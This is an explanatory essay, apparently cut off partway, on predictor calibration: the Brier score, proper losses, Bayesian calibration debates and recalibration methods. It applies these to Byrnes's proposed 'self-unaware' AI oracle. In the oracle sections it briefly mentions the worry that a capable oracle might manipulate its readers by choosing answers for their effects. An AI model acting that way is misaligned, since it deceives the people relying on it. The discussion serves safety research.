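# Whether a predictor can report calibrated uncertainty without any model of its own reliability

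## What calibration, a model of one's own reliability and a self-unaware oracle are

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a predictor gives and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when it forecasts 20%, and so on for every probability it uses. The predictor can be a person, a formula or a computer program. Meteorologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all measure calibration, because people who act on a probability need it to roughly match how often the event happens.

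Descriptions of calibration often make it sound like self-knowledge. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge medical images, describes it as expressing certainty that matches one's actual accuracy. This seems to require knowing how accurate one is, but that is disputed. One view is that a sufficiently good predictor will be calibrated without any estimate of its own competence. A second is that a separate module can handle calibration by keeping statistics on the predictor's past outputs. A third is that the predictor has to estimate its own competence. The dispute matters for a proposal from AI safety research for a "self-unaware oracle", a question-answering system with no concept of itself, whose users would still rely on the probabilities it gives them.

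### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The formal definition is short. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, takes it from work that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982:

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

Here Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the vertical bar means "given that". For every p the predictor uses, the event must happen on a fraction p of the occasions when it stated p. The formula contains only stated numbers and outcomes, so it does not depend on how the predictor arrived at its numbers.

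With a finite record, most numbers come up too rarely for anyone to check them one at a time. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and to compare averages. This gives the expected calibration error, which *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) writes as

ECE = Σ P(i) · |o(i) − e(i)|

where P(i) is the share of all predictions that fall into bin i, o(i) is the fraction of those in which the event happened, and e(i) is the average probability the predictor stated in that bin. Zero is the best value. A plot of o against e, which statisticians call a reliability diagram, shows the same comparison as a curve that should lie on the diagonal.

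Binning can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 72% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on 78 of them. On another hundred days the forecaster says 78%, and it rains on 72. Both forecasts are off by six points. But in a bin from 70% to 80%, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 75%, so the expected calibration error is zero.

Perfect calibration is a weak achievement by itself. For example, three forecasters might each state a chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on half the days. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on half of the days, when it rains nine times in ten, and 10% on the other half, when it rains one time in ten. Forecaster C sorts the days as B does but says 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 10%, and so is right nine times in ten.

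A and B are both calibrated and C is not, but C's forecasts are more useful than A's for planning a picnic. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, reflects this difference. It is the average of (F − Y)², where F is the stated probability and Y is the outcome, so lower scores are better. A is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on nine days in ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, so it scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. C is exactly right on nine days in ten and off by 1 on the tenth, so it scores 0.10.

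The Brier score splits into parts that explain these results. Take all the days with the same forecast p, and let o be the fraction of them on which it rained. The average squared miss on those days is

(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first piece is there because the number was wrong. The second would remain if the forecaster had said exactly o, because some of those days were wet and some dry. Averaged over all the forecasts, the second piece equals the variance of the weather as a whole minus the variance of o from one forecast value to another. So

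Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency of rain, so it depends only on the city. Resolution is the average of (o − r)² and measures how much the frequency of rain differs across the forecaster's stated probabilities. The reliability term is the average of (p − o)². Despite its name, it measures error, so for a calibrated forecaster it is zero. It is unrelated to a predictor's *reliability estimate*, which is discussed below. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) credits Sanders with splitting the score into two parts in 1963 and Murphy with the three-part version in 1973.

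| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability term | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B and C have the same resolution because they sort the days in the same way, and C's exaggeration worsens its score by only 0.01. A scores 0.16 worse than B because it doesn't sort the days at all. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) calls resolution perfect when the two are equal. Here, that would require the days given the same forecast to be either all wet or all dry.

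Reliability is also easier to repair than resolution. A clerk who kept C's forecasts for a year would notice that it rains on nine in ten of the days when C says 100% and on one in ten of the days when C says 0%. The clerk could then publish 90% and 10% instead, which would turn C into B. This wouldn't work for A, which says 50% every day, because any rule for rewriting that forecast would also give the same number every day. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, say that statistics can in principle always correct a forecast's reliability but cannot improve its resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of correction to define both terms. The reliability term is the score of the forecast as issued minus its score after correction (for C, 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01). Resolution is the score of a forecast that always states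 the long-run average minus the score of the corrected forecast (0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16).

People show the same separation. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that pictured white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an image classifier's predictions on display, and then took a test without them. They started out rather like forecaster C. Almost half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they put only about 70% of the cells on the right side of 50%. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, and one group saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than that accuracy warranted. This group became more cautious too, and its reliability term fell by 0.020, to 0.041. Its resolution rose by 0.010, but the data do not show a larger rise than in the groups that saw other displays. Much of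 the gain probably came from giving less extreme probabilities rather than from telling the cells apart better.

### Four meanings of "a model of its own reliability"

"A model of one's own reliability" can mean at least four things, and two people can disagree about whether calibration needs such a model only because they mean different things by it.

The weakest is first-order uncertainty, the probabilities that a predictor assigns to possible answers about the world. When B gives a 90% chance of rain, the forecast is about the weather. B may have reached it by noticing that it rained on nine out of ten past days with the same air pressure and wind, and that reasoning doesn't refer to B. Still, people say that someone who answers "90%" instead of "certainly" knows the limits of their knowledge, and in this weak sense every probability forecast comes with a model of reliability.

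Someone or something outside the predictor can estimate how likely its outputs are to be right. The clerk does this for C, using a record of past forecasts and the weather that followed. C has no such estimate and need not know that the clerk exists. The public still gets calibrated forecasts, because it sees only the clerk's corrected figures. Whether one calls C calibrated, or only the office that includes both C and the clerk, depends partly on where one draws the boundary of "the predictor".

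A reliability estimate can also be part of the predictor. For example, a weather program might store the typical size of its past errors and widen its forecast ranges accordingly, or a neural network (a program that learns from examples) might have a second output that estimates the chance that the first is right. The estimate is about the predictor and affects its output, but it can be just a number. The weather program does not have to represent that it is a program or that anyone reads its forecasts.

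The most demanding meaning is a representation of oneself as a thing in the world, such as a program that runs on a certain computer and produces the answers that certain people read. Having information about oneself is not enough. *Predictions & Self-awareness* illustrates the difference with animals in front of a mirror. Some notice a moving, animal-like thing, and only some of those realise that the thing is them. Similarly, an AI system can learn facts about itself from its training data without realising that it is the system they describe. A system could also realise this and still have no idea how often its answers are right, so this meaning does not include the earlier ones.

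Whether a predictor can report calibrated uncertainty without a model of its own reliability depends on what counts as such a model. If first-order uncertainty counts, the answer is trivially no, because a predictor without any has no probabilities to report. If the phrase means a representation of oneself as a thing in the world, the definition of calibration gives no reason to require one, and an argument for it would need another basis, such as predictions that themselves change what happens. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone needs to hold an estimate of the predictor's reliability and, if so, whether that estimate can stay outside the predictor.

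### A world-model with no "me"

The whole point of the self-unaware oracle is that it has no concept of itself, so finding that it needs one would matter far more than it would for most predictors. Steven Byrnes proposed the design in July 2019 in a blog post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he labelled preliminary brainstorming and later described as his first attempt at an original contribution to AI safety.

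In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The long-standing worry is that a very capable oracle might manipulate its readers by choosing answers for their effects on them. Byrnes wanted to remove the knowledge that such manipulation would need. Byrnes's system learns from a great deal of data, perhaps the whole internet, by filling in parts that its training procedure has hidden. In doing so, it builds a world-model, a representation of how things are and what will happen. The system is self-unaware if its world-model does not single out the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as special.

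The world-model can still contain facts about the system. Byrnes imagines the system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The world-model may well contain information from news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer, and this information may be correct. But it will not include the fact that the project is "me", because the world-model contains no "me". Byrnes compares this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", and argues that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective.

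Such a system cannot take a question in the ordinary way, since it does not represent itself as having an input or an output. People instead query it from outside, with simple interface code that searches the world-model. To get a cure for cancer, they would have the code look for the "least improbable scenario" in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. The result might be a story in which a university scientist combines an immune therapy X with a blood therapy Y and finds that together they cure all cancers. The code writes the story to disk and stops, and people then combine X and Y themselves.

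If the system keeps reading after its first success, it will find news reports about the oracle in Mexico, and its world-model will come to include a model of that oracle. Byrnes expects this model to be imperfect, because a perfect one would have to simulate the whole system, including the simulation, and so on without end. The system can only apply the rules of thumb it would apply to any other machine, using information that anyone could have. If someone then asks it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might describe the scientists in Mexico getting the cure from their oracle. To avoid this, Byrnes suggests asking for the least improbable scenario in which a group *without access to any AI oracle* finds the cure.

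A strict separation between the world-model and everything about how the system builds and processes it, including which variable holds what and what the program is computing at this moment, is supposed to keep the "me" out. If the system is consolidating its knowledge of anthropology, the world-model contains the anthropology but not the fact that the system is consolidating it. Byrnes hoped programmers could label each variable as belonging to one side or the other and then check, perhaps by formal proof, that the two never mix.

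In the comments under the post, he sketched what this might look like, though he called the example unrealistic. A controller starts with an enormous collection of equally weighted candidate world-models, none of which contains anything labelled "me" or "my actions". It runs them all forward, compares each one's prediction with the next bit of data, and shifts weight towards those that did well. After 100,000 years' worth of video, it hands over the single best one. The controller does something like the clerk's work. Its weights summarise how well each candidate has predicted so far, but they sit outside the candidates and stay with the controller when the best one is put to use.

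### Whether anyone could build it

Byrnes soon found mistakes in the post and marked them in the text. He had described any program that takes inputs, runs a deterministic computation and returns an output as an example of a self-unaware system. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, can also be deterministic. Byrnes had used such agents as his example of systems that do represent themselves. He withdrew the claim, saying it was wrong by the definition he used everywhere else.

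Byrnes's other, more fundamental correction concerns his example of an idealised computer running Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that searches all computable ways of predicting the data and favours the simplest that fit. He had written that its world-model would surely not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". But that depends on what is in the predictive program the method selects, which he later called "not so obvious". The same uncertainty applies to any trained system, because engineers understand the procedure that searches for a good predictor far better than they understand the predictor it finds.

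The same commenter argued that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a search for good predictors may favour ones that know this about themselves. Byrnes's other two illustrations, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, could both end up self-aware, and the second sounded to the commenter like a description of people. The commenter added that nobody knew how to prevent this or tell in advance whether it would happen. The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle, if one existed, would probably avoid the problems of goal-seeking agents, and objected only to the premise that anyone could make one. Byrnes largely agreed, and wrote that he was still trying to understand how to program the separation and whether a world-model could remain strong with it in place. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a January 2023 post,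 reached a similar conclusion about a closely related idea, an oracle that does not account for the impact of its own predictions. It said that such an oracle would be ideal for safety but was unlikely to arise by default, and that there was no known way to set up training to make one more likely.

In August 2019, about two weeks after the proposal, Byrnes published *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* to replace it. He called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" because he now thought that a system trained only to fill in hidden data could make a safe oracle without it, given some limits on its training and use. In a footnote he added that cutting off reflective information might make the world-model worse, since "it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something". Knowing the source of a belief is a large part of knowing how far to trust it, so the strict separation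 may remove the kind of information a reliability estimate would use.

Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes judged that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He cared about whether any step in a computation happens because of its expected effects outside the computation. His new example was a learner that must predict, among other things, the activity of its own network a moment earlier. It might learn some simple patterns and continue to mispredict others, without ever trying to influence what it will see next. If that is correct, a predictor can model its own workings and still lack the dangerous property, so a ban on all self-modelling forbids more than safety requires. The original proposal is still the useful one for questions about calibration, because it rules out all self-modelling.

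### Where the oracle's probabilities come in

The original proposal uses the oracle's probabilities as one check against dangerous scenarios. Suppose that the most likely scenario in which cancer disappears is one in which a plague wipes out humanity. The users reject it and ask for the next one, which involves a promising chemical. That chemical might also start a plague that the scenario doesn't mention. Byrnes replies that the oracle is estimating what ordinary people might plausibly do in a world without AI, and that users can check that the scenarios' probabilities are not "outlandishly small". They can also ask follow-up questions, such as how the therapy would probably affect people's lifespans.

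To find the most probable scenario, the oracle only needs to rank them. If it stated the square of every probability, the order would stay the same. The users' check, however, depends on the size of the number. With squared probabilities, a scenario with a true chance of one in a thousand would be reported as one in a million, and users might throw out a good cure. An oracle that erred in the other direction would let through scenarios that should have alarmed them. A small number isn't alarming in itself, because even an ordinary scenario has a probability of about one in a thousand if it is told in ten details, each 50% likely given the ones before. To use the check at all, people need the oracle to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities correspond at least roughly to frequencies.

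Under the strict separation, the oracle can still have first-order uncertainty, and people outside can still keep a track record of its answers, but its world-model cannot represent the oracle as itself. The system could therefore contain an estimate of its own reliability without recognizing it as such. For example, the oracle might read in a newspaper that the oracle in Mexico, which is in fact itself, gets one medical question in five wrong, and store this as a fact like any other. Nothing in the design would connect that fact with the probability it is about to write to disk.

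## The view that good prediction is calibrated without any self-estimate

On the first view, a predictor that forecasts the world well enough will be calibrated without any information about itself. If so, it does not matter that a self-unaware oracle cannot connect its error rate, as reported in a newspaper, with its own answers. One argument for this view comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of data, and another comes from how engineers train predictors.

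### Three heads in a row

Suppose a forecaster draws a coin from a large bag. The coins differ in their bias, the long-run share of tosses that land heads, and the forecaster knows that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common. The coin lands heads on its first three tosses, and someone asks for the probability that the fourth will too.

A coin with bias θ gives three heads in a row with probability θ³ and four with probability θ⁴. Averaged over all the biases in the bag, these come to 1/4 and 1/5, so

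P(fourth head | three heads) = (1/5) / (1/4) = 0.8

After r heads in n tosses, the answer is (r + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Philip Dawid uses as an example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). If people toss 20,000 coins from this bag three times each, about 5,000 will land heads every time. About 4,000 of those will land heads on the fourth toss, which matches the forecast of 80%. The forecasts also match the results for coins that show two heads, one or none.

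The calculation contains only coins, tosses and their probabilities, with no term for the forecaster or how often the forecaster has been right. In general, if a forecaster starts from the correct probabilities and conditions on the data (replaces each probability with its value given what has happened), then a fraction p of the cases that receive the answer p will be successes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) proves that when a forecaster starts with a set of candidate distributions, conditioning is still calibrated, and any calibrated rule whose answers cannot be narrowed further is a generalized form of conditioning.

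One might reply that 0.8 does describe the forecaster, because someone who knew the coin's actual bias would give that instead. The number reflects both the randomness of the toss and the forecaster's ignorance about the coin. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated predictor may give 50% because it knows that a coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Distinguishing these cases seems to require some inspection of the predictor.

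But a second forecast about the coin is enough to measure what the forecaster doesn't know about its bias. After three heads, the forecaster's probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 4/5 × 5/6, or about 0.667. For a coin known to have a bias of 0.8, it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The difference of 0.027 is the average squared distance between 0.8 and the actual biases of coins that have shown three heads. Johnson and colleagues proved more generally that if a model gives calibrated probabilities for pairs of independent outcomes of the same case, its pair forecasts also reveal how far, on average, its single forecasts lie from the true probabilities. Forecasts that are entirely about the world can therefore provide an estimate of the predictor's ignorance, although training such a model takes paired data, such as two people's labels for the same ambiguous picture.

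### The weights in Byrnes's mixture

In the comments under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes describes a collection of world-models that learns in much the same way as the coin forecaster. In the Bayesian version, the controller multiplies each candidate model's weight by the probability that model gave to the bit that came next, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For the coin, the candidates are the possible biases, and three heads multiply the weight of bias θ by θ³.

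These weights are higher for candidates that have predicted better, so a critic could say that they already are a reliability estimate. Suppose there are two candidates with equal starting weights, one that always gives heads a 90% chance and one that always gives it 50%. Three heads in a row multiply their weights by 0.729 and 0.125, which rescale to 0.85 and 0.15. The 0.85 is the probability that the coin has a 90% chance of heads, and it also summarises how well the first candidate has predicted compared with the second. The critic's description is tempting because the arithmetic is the same on both readings.

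But the weights only rank the candidates against one another and don't measure how often any of them is right. If the coin is fair, the 50% candidate will have nearly all the weight after enough tosses, though anyone who uses it to bet on tosses will lose about half the bets. The weights also don't show how well the mixture as a whole predicts. Because the controller rescales them after every bit, they add up to 1 however badly all the candidates do, and the least bad of a thousand poor world-models can finish with a weight close to 1. A reliability estimate would require comparing the system's own forecasts with what happened, which the controller doesn't need to do.

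Byrnes's sketch also departs from the Bayesian argument at the last step, where the controller outputs "the one best world-model" and drops the rest. In the example with two candidates, the mixture's forecast after three heads is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84, which is calibrated if the bag holds equal numbers of the two kinds of coin. The winning candidate alone gives 0.90, six percentage points too high. A longer record shrinks this gap when one candidate becomes much more probable than the other. However, 100,000 years of video could not separate two world-models that agree about all of it but disagree about which chemical cures cancer. To get calibrated answers from this argument, the designers would have to keep using the weighted mixture when people query the system.

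### What training rewards

Engineers train most predictors in use by adjusting their internal numbers, step by step, to lower a loss, which is a penalty computed from the stated probability and the outcome. These predictors do not apply Bayes' rule to a list of candidates. A loss is proper if its expected value is smallest when the stated probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does equally well. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, is strictly proper, and so is log loss, the usual choice for neural networks. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has a lower one, 0.40.

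Now suppose that a predictor gives 0.7 in some group of cases, and the event happens in 60% of them. Its expected log loss there is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If it gave 0.6 instead, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The uncorrected forecast does slightly worse than an answer of 50%, which would give a loss of 0.693. Any adjustment that turns these 0.7s into 0.6s therefore lowers the loss, and training until no such adjustment remains will produce a calibrated predictor. The finished predictor can give 0.6 without representing that it used to be overconfident.

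Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They consider rules that change a predictor's stated probability based only on that number, such as "replace every 0.7 with 0.6". Their simplest result is that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss. If the event happens 70% of the time when the predictor gives 0.7, no replacement for 0.7 lowers the expected loss, but if it happens 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 does. A predictor that satisfies this condition can still be far from the best one possible, as is forecaster A, who gives a 50% chance of rain every day.

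Practical systems only come close to this condition, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version with margins. It allows only smooth rewriting rules, in which the corrections applied to two stated probabilities never differ by more than the probabilities themselves do. The "post-processing gap" is the most that such a rule can take off the expected squared miss. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (Y − v)·η(v), where v is the stated probability, Y is the outcome, and η can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than v. The two quantities limit each other:

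(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The square of a predictor's smooth calibration error is at most its gap, the largest reduction in squared loss that a smooth correction to its predictions can achieve. For a predictor that always gives 0.7 when the frequency is 0.6, the error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, so the squared error equals the gap. If no smooth correction can lower a predictor's loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of limits holds for log loss, with the corrections applied to the log-odds of the prediction v, ln(v/(1 − v)), instead of to v.

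The theorem concerns expected loss over the whole population of cases, and a predictor can do well on its training examples without doing well on the population. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Engineers trained those networks to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss did not imply a low loss on new pictures. The two losses tend to be closer in networks trained on very large datasets, and many of those networks are well calibrated.

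Training must also be able to produce the rewritten predictor, and sometimes it cannot. Logistic regression, for example, passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. In a counterexample from the same paper, half of the cases have outcome 0, with an input x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The outcome is therefore 1 half of the time when x is between −1 and 1, and always 1 when x is above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot be flat in the middle and jump at the edges, so the curve with the lowest log loss gives about 67% at x = 0.5, where the frequency is 50%, and about 90% at x = 1.5, where it is 100%. Logistic regression could also predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

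Deep networks are more flexible, since one or two extra layers can apply a smooth rule for rewriting predictions. Błasiok and colleagues consider training that minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. They prove that the smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, provided the family of predictors allows such rewriting and the rewriting adds at most one unit of complexity. They also expect the standard training algorithm to find such easy improvements, but call this conjecture informal and speculative.

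One could describe the last layers of such a network as correcting its overconfidence, in which case the correction is a fixed function from one number to another. Information about past errors entered through the loss during training, and the finished network needs neither a record of them nor an estimate of how often it is right. These results concern events that either happen or don't, and extending them to whole answers written by a language model raises a separate problem.

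### A bag of fair coins

Both arguments depend on the predictor meeting cases that match the ones it started from. The coin forecaster assumed a mixed bag. This assumption is its prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any data. Suppose the forecaster keeps this prior but every coin in the bag is fair.

| Heads in three tosses | Forecast for the fourth toss | Mixed bag: share of coins | Mixed bag: heads on the fourth toss | Fair coins: share of coins | Fair coins: heads on the fourth toss |
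|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 25% | 40% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 25% | 60% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 25% | 80% | 12.5% | 50% |

After three heads, the forecaster still gives heads a probability of 0.8, but the next toss lands heads half the time. The expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.15. The forecaster's arithmetic is correct, and the calculation for any one coin would not reveal the problem.

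More tosses of the same coin would fix this. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast is 51/102, or exactly 0.5. More generally, Dawid says that under mild assumptions, forecasts approach the true probabilities and so become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the process that produces the data and the prior does not exclude any part of the model. If the model leaves out the true process, even unlimited data may not help. Johnson and colleagues fitted several standard methods to a pattern that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, two of them, a Gaussian process classifier and an ensemble of networks, became highly confident but stayed wrong where the pattern varied in a way their assumptions ruled out.

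### The Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster cannot foresee this kind of failure in their own forecasts. Dawid proved this for someone who forecasts the chance of rain every day, learns the outcome before making the next forecast, and is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose a rule selects infinitely many days using only information available before each day's outcome, such as whether the forecast is near 30% or whether it rained the day before. The forecaster must then assign probability 1 to the claim that the difference between the frequency of rain on those days and the average forecast for them will approach zero.

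The proof works because the forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the outcome. Given everything known the day before, the forecaster expects the outcome minus the forecast to be zero on average. These differences therefore add up like winnings in a fair game, and Dawid shows that their average shrinks to zero with probability 1 under the forecaster's own beliefs. So the person who believes in the mixed bag is just as certain of long-run calibration as someone who knows what is in the bag.

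In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster names a temperature each evening that they think the next day's maximum in Denver has a 50% chance of exceeding. To a coherent forecaster, these events are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster must treat this as a coincidence that had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. They may name higher temperatures in future if past readings support that. But they cannot use the 80% rate as a reason to give tomorrow's 50% event a probability of 80%. That would give one event two probabilities on the same information, and Dawid concludes that anyone who corrects day-by-day forecasts in this way is incoherent.

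Dawid thought this was a defect, because no realistic forecaster is certain of being well calibrated and a theory of rationality should not require such certainty. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, accepted the theorem and defended the forecaster. He argued that a full set of prior probabilities already includes a response to every possible run of data, including 80 hot days in 100, so it is unclear why the forecaster should later change anything. Kadane added that no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the limit, and that no human could write down such a prior. This last point weakens the defence in practice, because the priors people do write down leave out most of what could happen.

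*The calibration question* (1984) goes further in the Bayesian's favour, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. It proposes a different definition, under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. But the forecaster with the wrong bag is also coherent and so counts as well calibrated. Calibration in this sense therefore doesn't ensure that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

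The dispute returned in a more mathematical form in 2013, when Belot showed in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that for any forecasting system, the infinite sequences of outcomes on which it is calibrated form a "meagre" set. Such a set can be divided into a list of pieces, possibly infinitely many, and whatever has happened so far, further data could rule out any given piece. Calibration is rare in this sense, yet Bayesians are certain that they will be calibrated. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot made the same complaint about theorems by which Bayesians are sure that they will find the truth, and said that these theorems make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

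Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that meagreness is a poor measure of what is typical. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half also form a meagre set, so by Belot's standard anyone who believes a coin is fair would count as arrogant. A person who gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain that the running share of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply misses Belot's best argument, which requires only that some doubt about one's own success be *permissible*.

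Bayesians can allow for that doubt if they relax their assumptions. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, concludes that Belot's argument works against Bayesians who use exact probabilities but not against those who allow imprecise ones. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) answers that the worry mostly disappears for large but finite numbers of observations.

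Much of this exchange does not concern people who use forecasts, because they only ever see finite records, but it does matter to them that the forecaster's certainty depends on the prior. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* that the closely related theorem about convergence to the truth gives no objective or external guarantee, though it does show that a coherent person cannot consistently be a sceptic about learning from experience. She quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who held that it makes no sense to ask Bayesians why they dismiss the possibility of failure, because the zero probability they give it is simply their degree of belief. This may satisfy the forecaster, but it cannot help anyone else tell a good prior from a bad one, since people with either are equally certain.

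### Richer priors and outside checks

One reply to the fair-coin case is that the forecaster's prior was too narrow. A wider prior could give half its weight to the mixed bag and half to the hypothesis that all the coins are fair. Suppose the forecaster then tosses 100 coins three times each, and 25 of them land the same way all three times, which is the average for fair coins. This result favours the fair-coin hypothesis by about 480,000 to 1. For the next coin that lands heads three times, the forecast will be 0.50 instead of 0.80. The forecaster has corrected the error by learning about coins and still has no estimate of their own reliability.

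This reply works well when someone has thought of the right alternative. But the richer prior still assumes that the tosses of a given coin are independent of one another. If a device strictly alternated heads and tails, the forecast would settle near 0.5 and half of the tosses would land heads, so the forecast would pass the simplest check of calibration. Dawid's theorem suggests a stricter check, restricted to the tosses that follow a head, and none of those land heads. A forecaster could add alternation to the prior, but other omissions would remain. Dawid doubted that any prior could take account of its own calibration record fully enough to escape the problem, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Draper (2006) says in *Coherence and calibration* that vaguer priors sometimes produce good calibration and sometimes don't, and that Bayesian work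 needs calibration as a guide alongside coherence.

Dawid's answer was to check the model from outside. He noted that the paradox is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because nobody regards the program as infallible. Its users rely on it while it seems to work, and change or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. Dawid thought that people should treat their own probabilities just as tentatively, even though this is incoherent by Bayesian standards. He admitted that the revised forecasts might not be better calibrated.

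Relying on model checking means giving up part of the first view. The program can still make each forecast without any term for itself, but someone has to store its forecasts, compare them with what happened and judge how far to trust the next one. In the medical case, the people who maintain the program keep this reliability estimate, so the program does not need to contain it.

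## The view that an outside module can supply calibration from past outputs

On the second view, a routine procedure called a recalibrator can produce the calibrated probabilities, replacing the people who check Dawid's medical program. It uses a track record, meaning stored pairs of past outputs and outcomes, to turn each new output into a corrected probability. The clerk who publishes 90% whenever forecaster C says 100% is a simple example.

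Dawid found that a coherent forecaster cannot revise tomorrow's 50% on the grounds that events given 50% have happened 80 times in 100. The clerk can, because the clerk treats the forecaster's "50%" as evidence about the weather, like a low barometer reading, and on past days with this evidence the event happened 80% of the time. The clerk can do this without understanding how the forecaster works or telling the forecaster about the correction.

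### A lookup table for forecaster C

The simplest recalibrator is a lookup table, which machine-learning researchers call histogram binning. To build it, one sorts past outputs into bins and computes how often the event happened in each. That frequency becomes the corrected probability for every new output in that bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that this frequency also minimizes the total squared error in the bin. C's table has two entries, which replace 100% with 90% and 0% with 10%.

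The clerk has to estimate the 90% from a finite record. If it really rains on 90% of the days when C says 100%, the frequency over n such days has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), or 0.3/√n. About 95% of the time, the observed frequency will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. To fix the number within three percentage points, the clerk therefore needs

1.96 × 0.3/√n = 0.03, so n ≈ 384

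C forecasts 100% on half of all days, so this takes about 770 days, a little over two years. After one year the margin is still more than four points. The calculation assumes that the days are independent, so if C's mistakes come in runs, as wet weather does, the clerk will need a longer record.

Correcting a forecaster who uses the whole range of probabilities takes more past forecasts. Near 50%, the same precision requires about 1,070 cases. A table of ten bins, with equal numbers of forecasts in each, would need more than 10,000 forecasts, or nearly thirty years of daily ones.

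### Corrections with an assumed shape

One can manage with fewer cases by assuming a shape for the correction. Many neural networks that answer yes-or-no questions first compute a raw score z and then convert it into a probability with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling replaces that probability with

q = σ(az + b)

and chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the track record. Temperature scaling uses a single number T, the "temperature", and divides the score by it. When there are several possible answers, the network has a score z_k for each one, and the corrected probability of answer k is

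q_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

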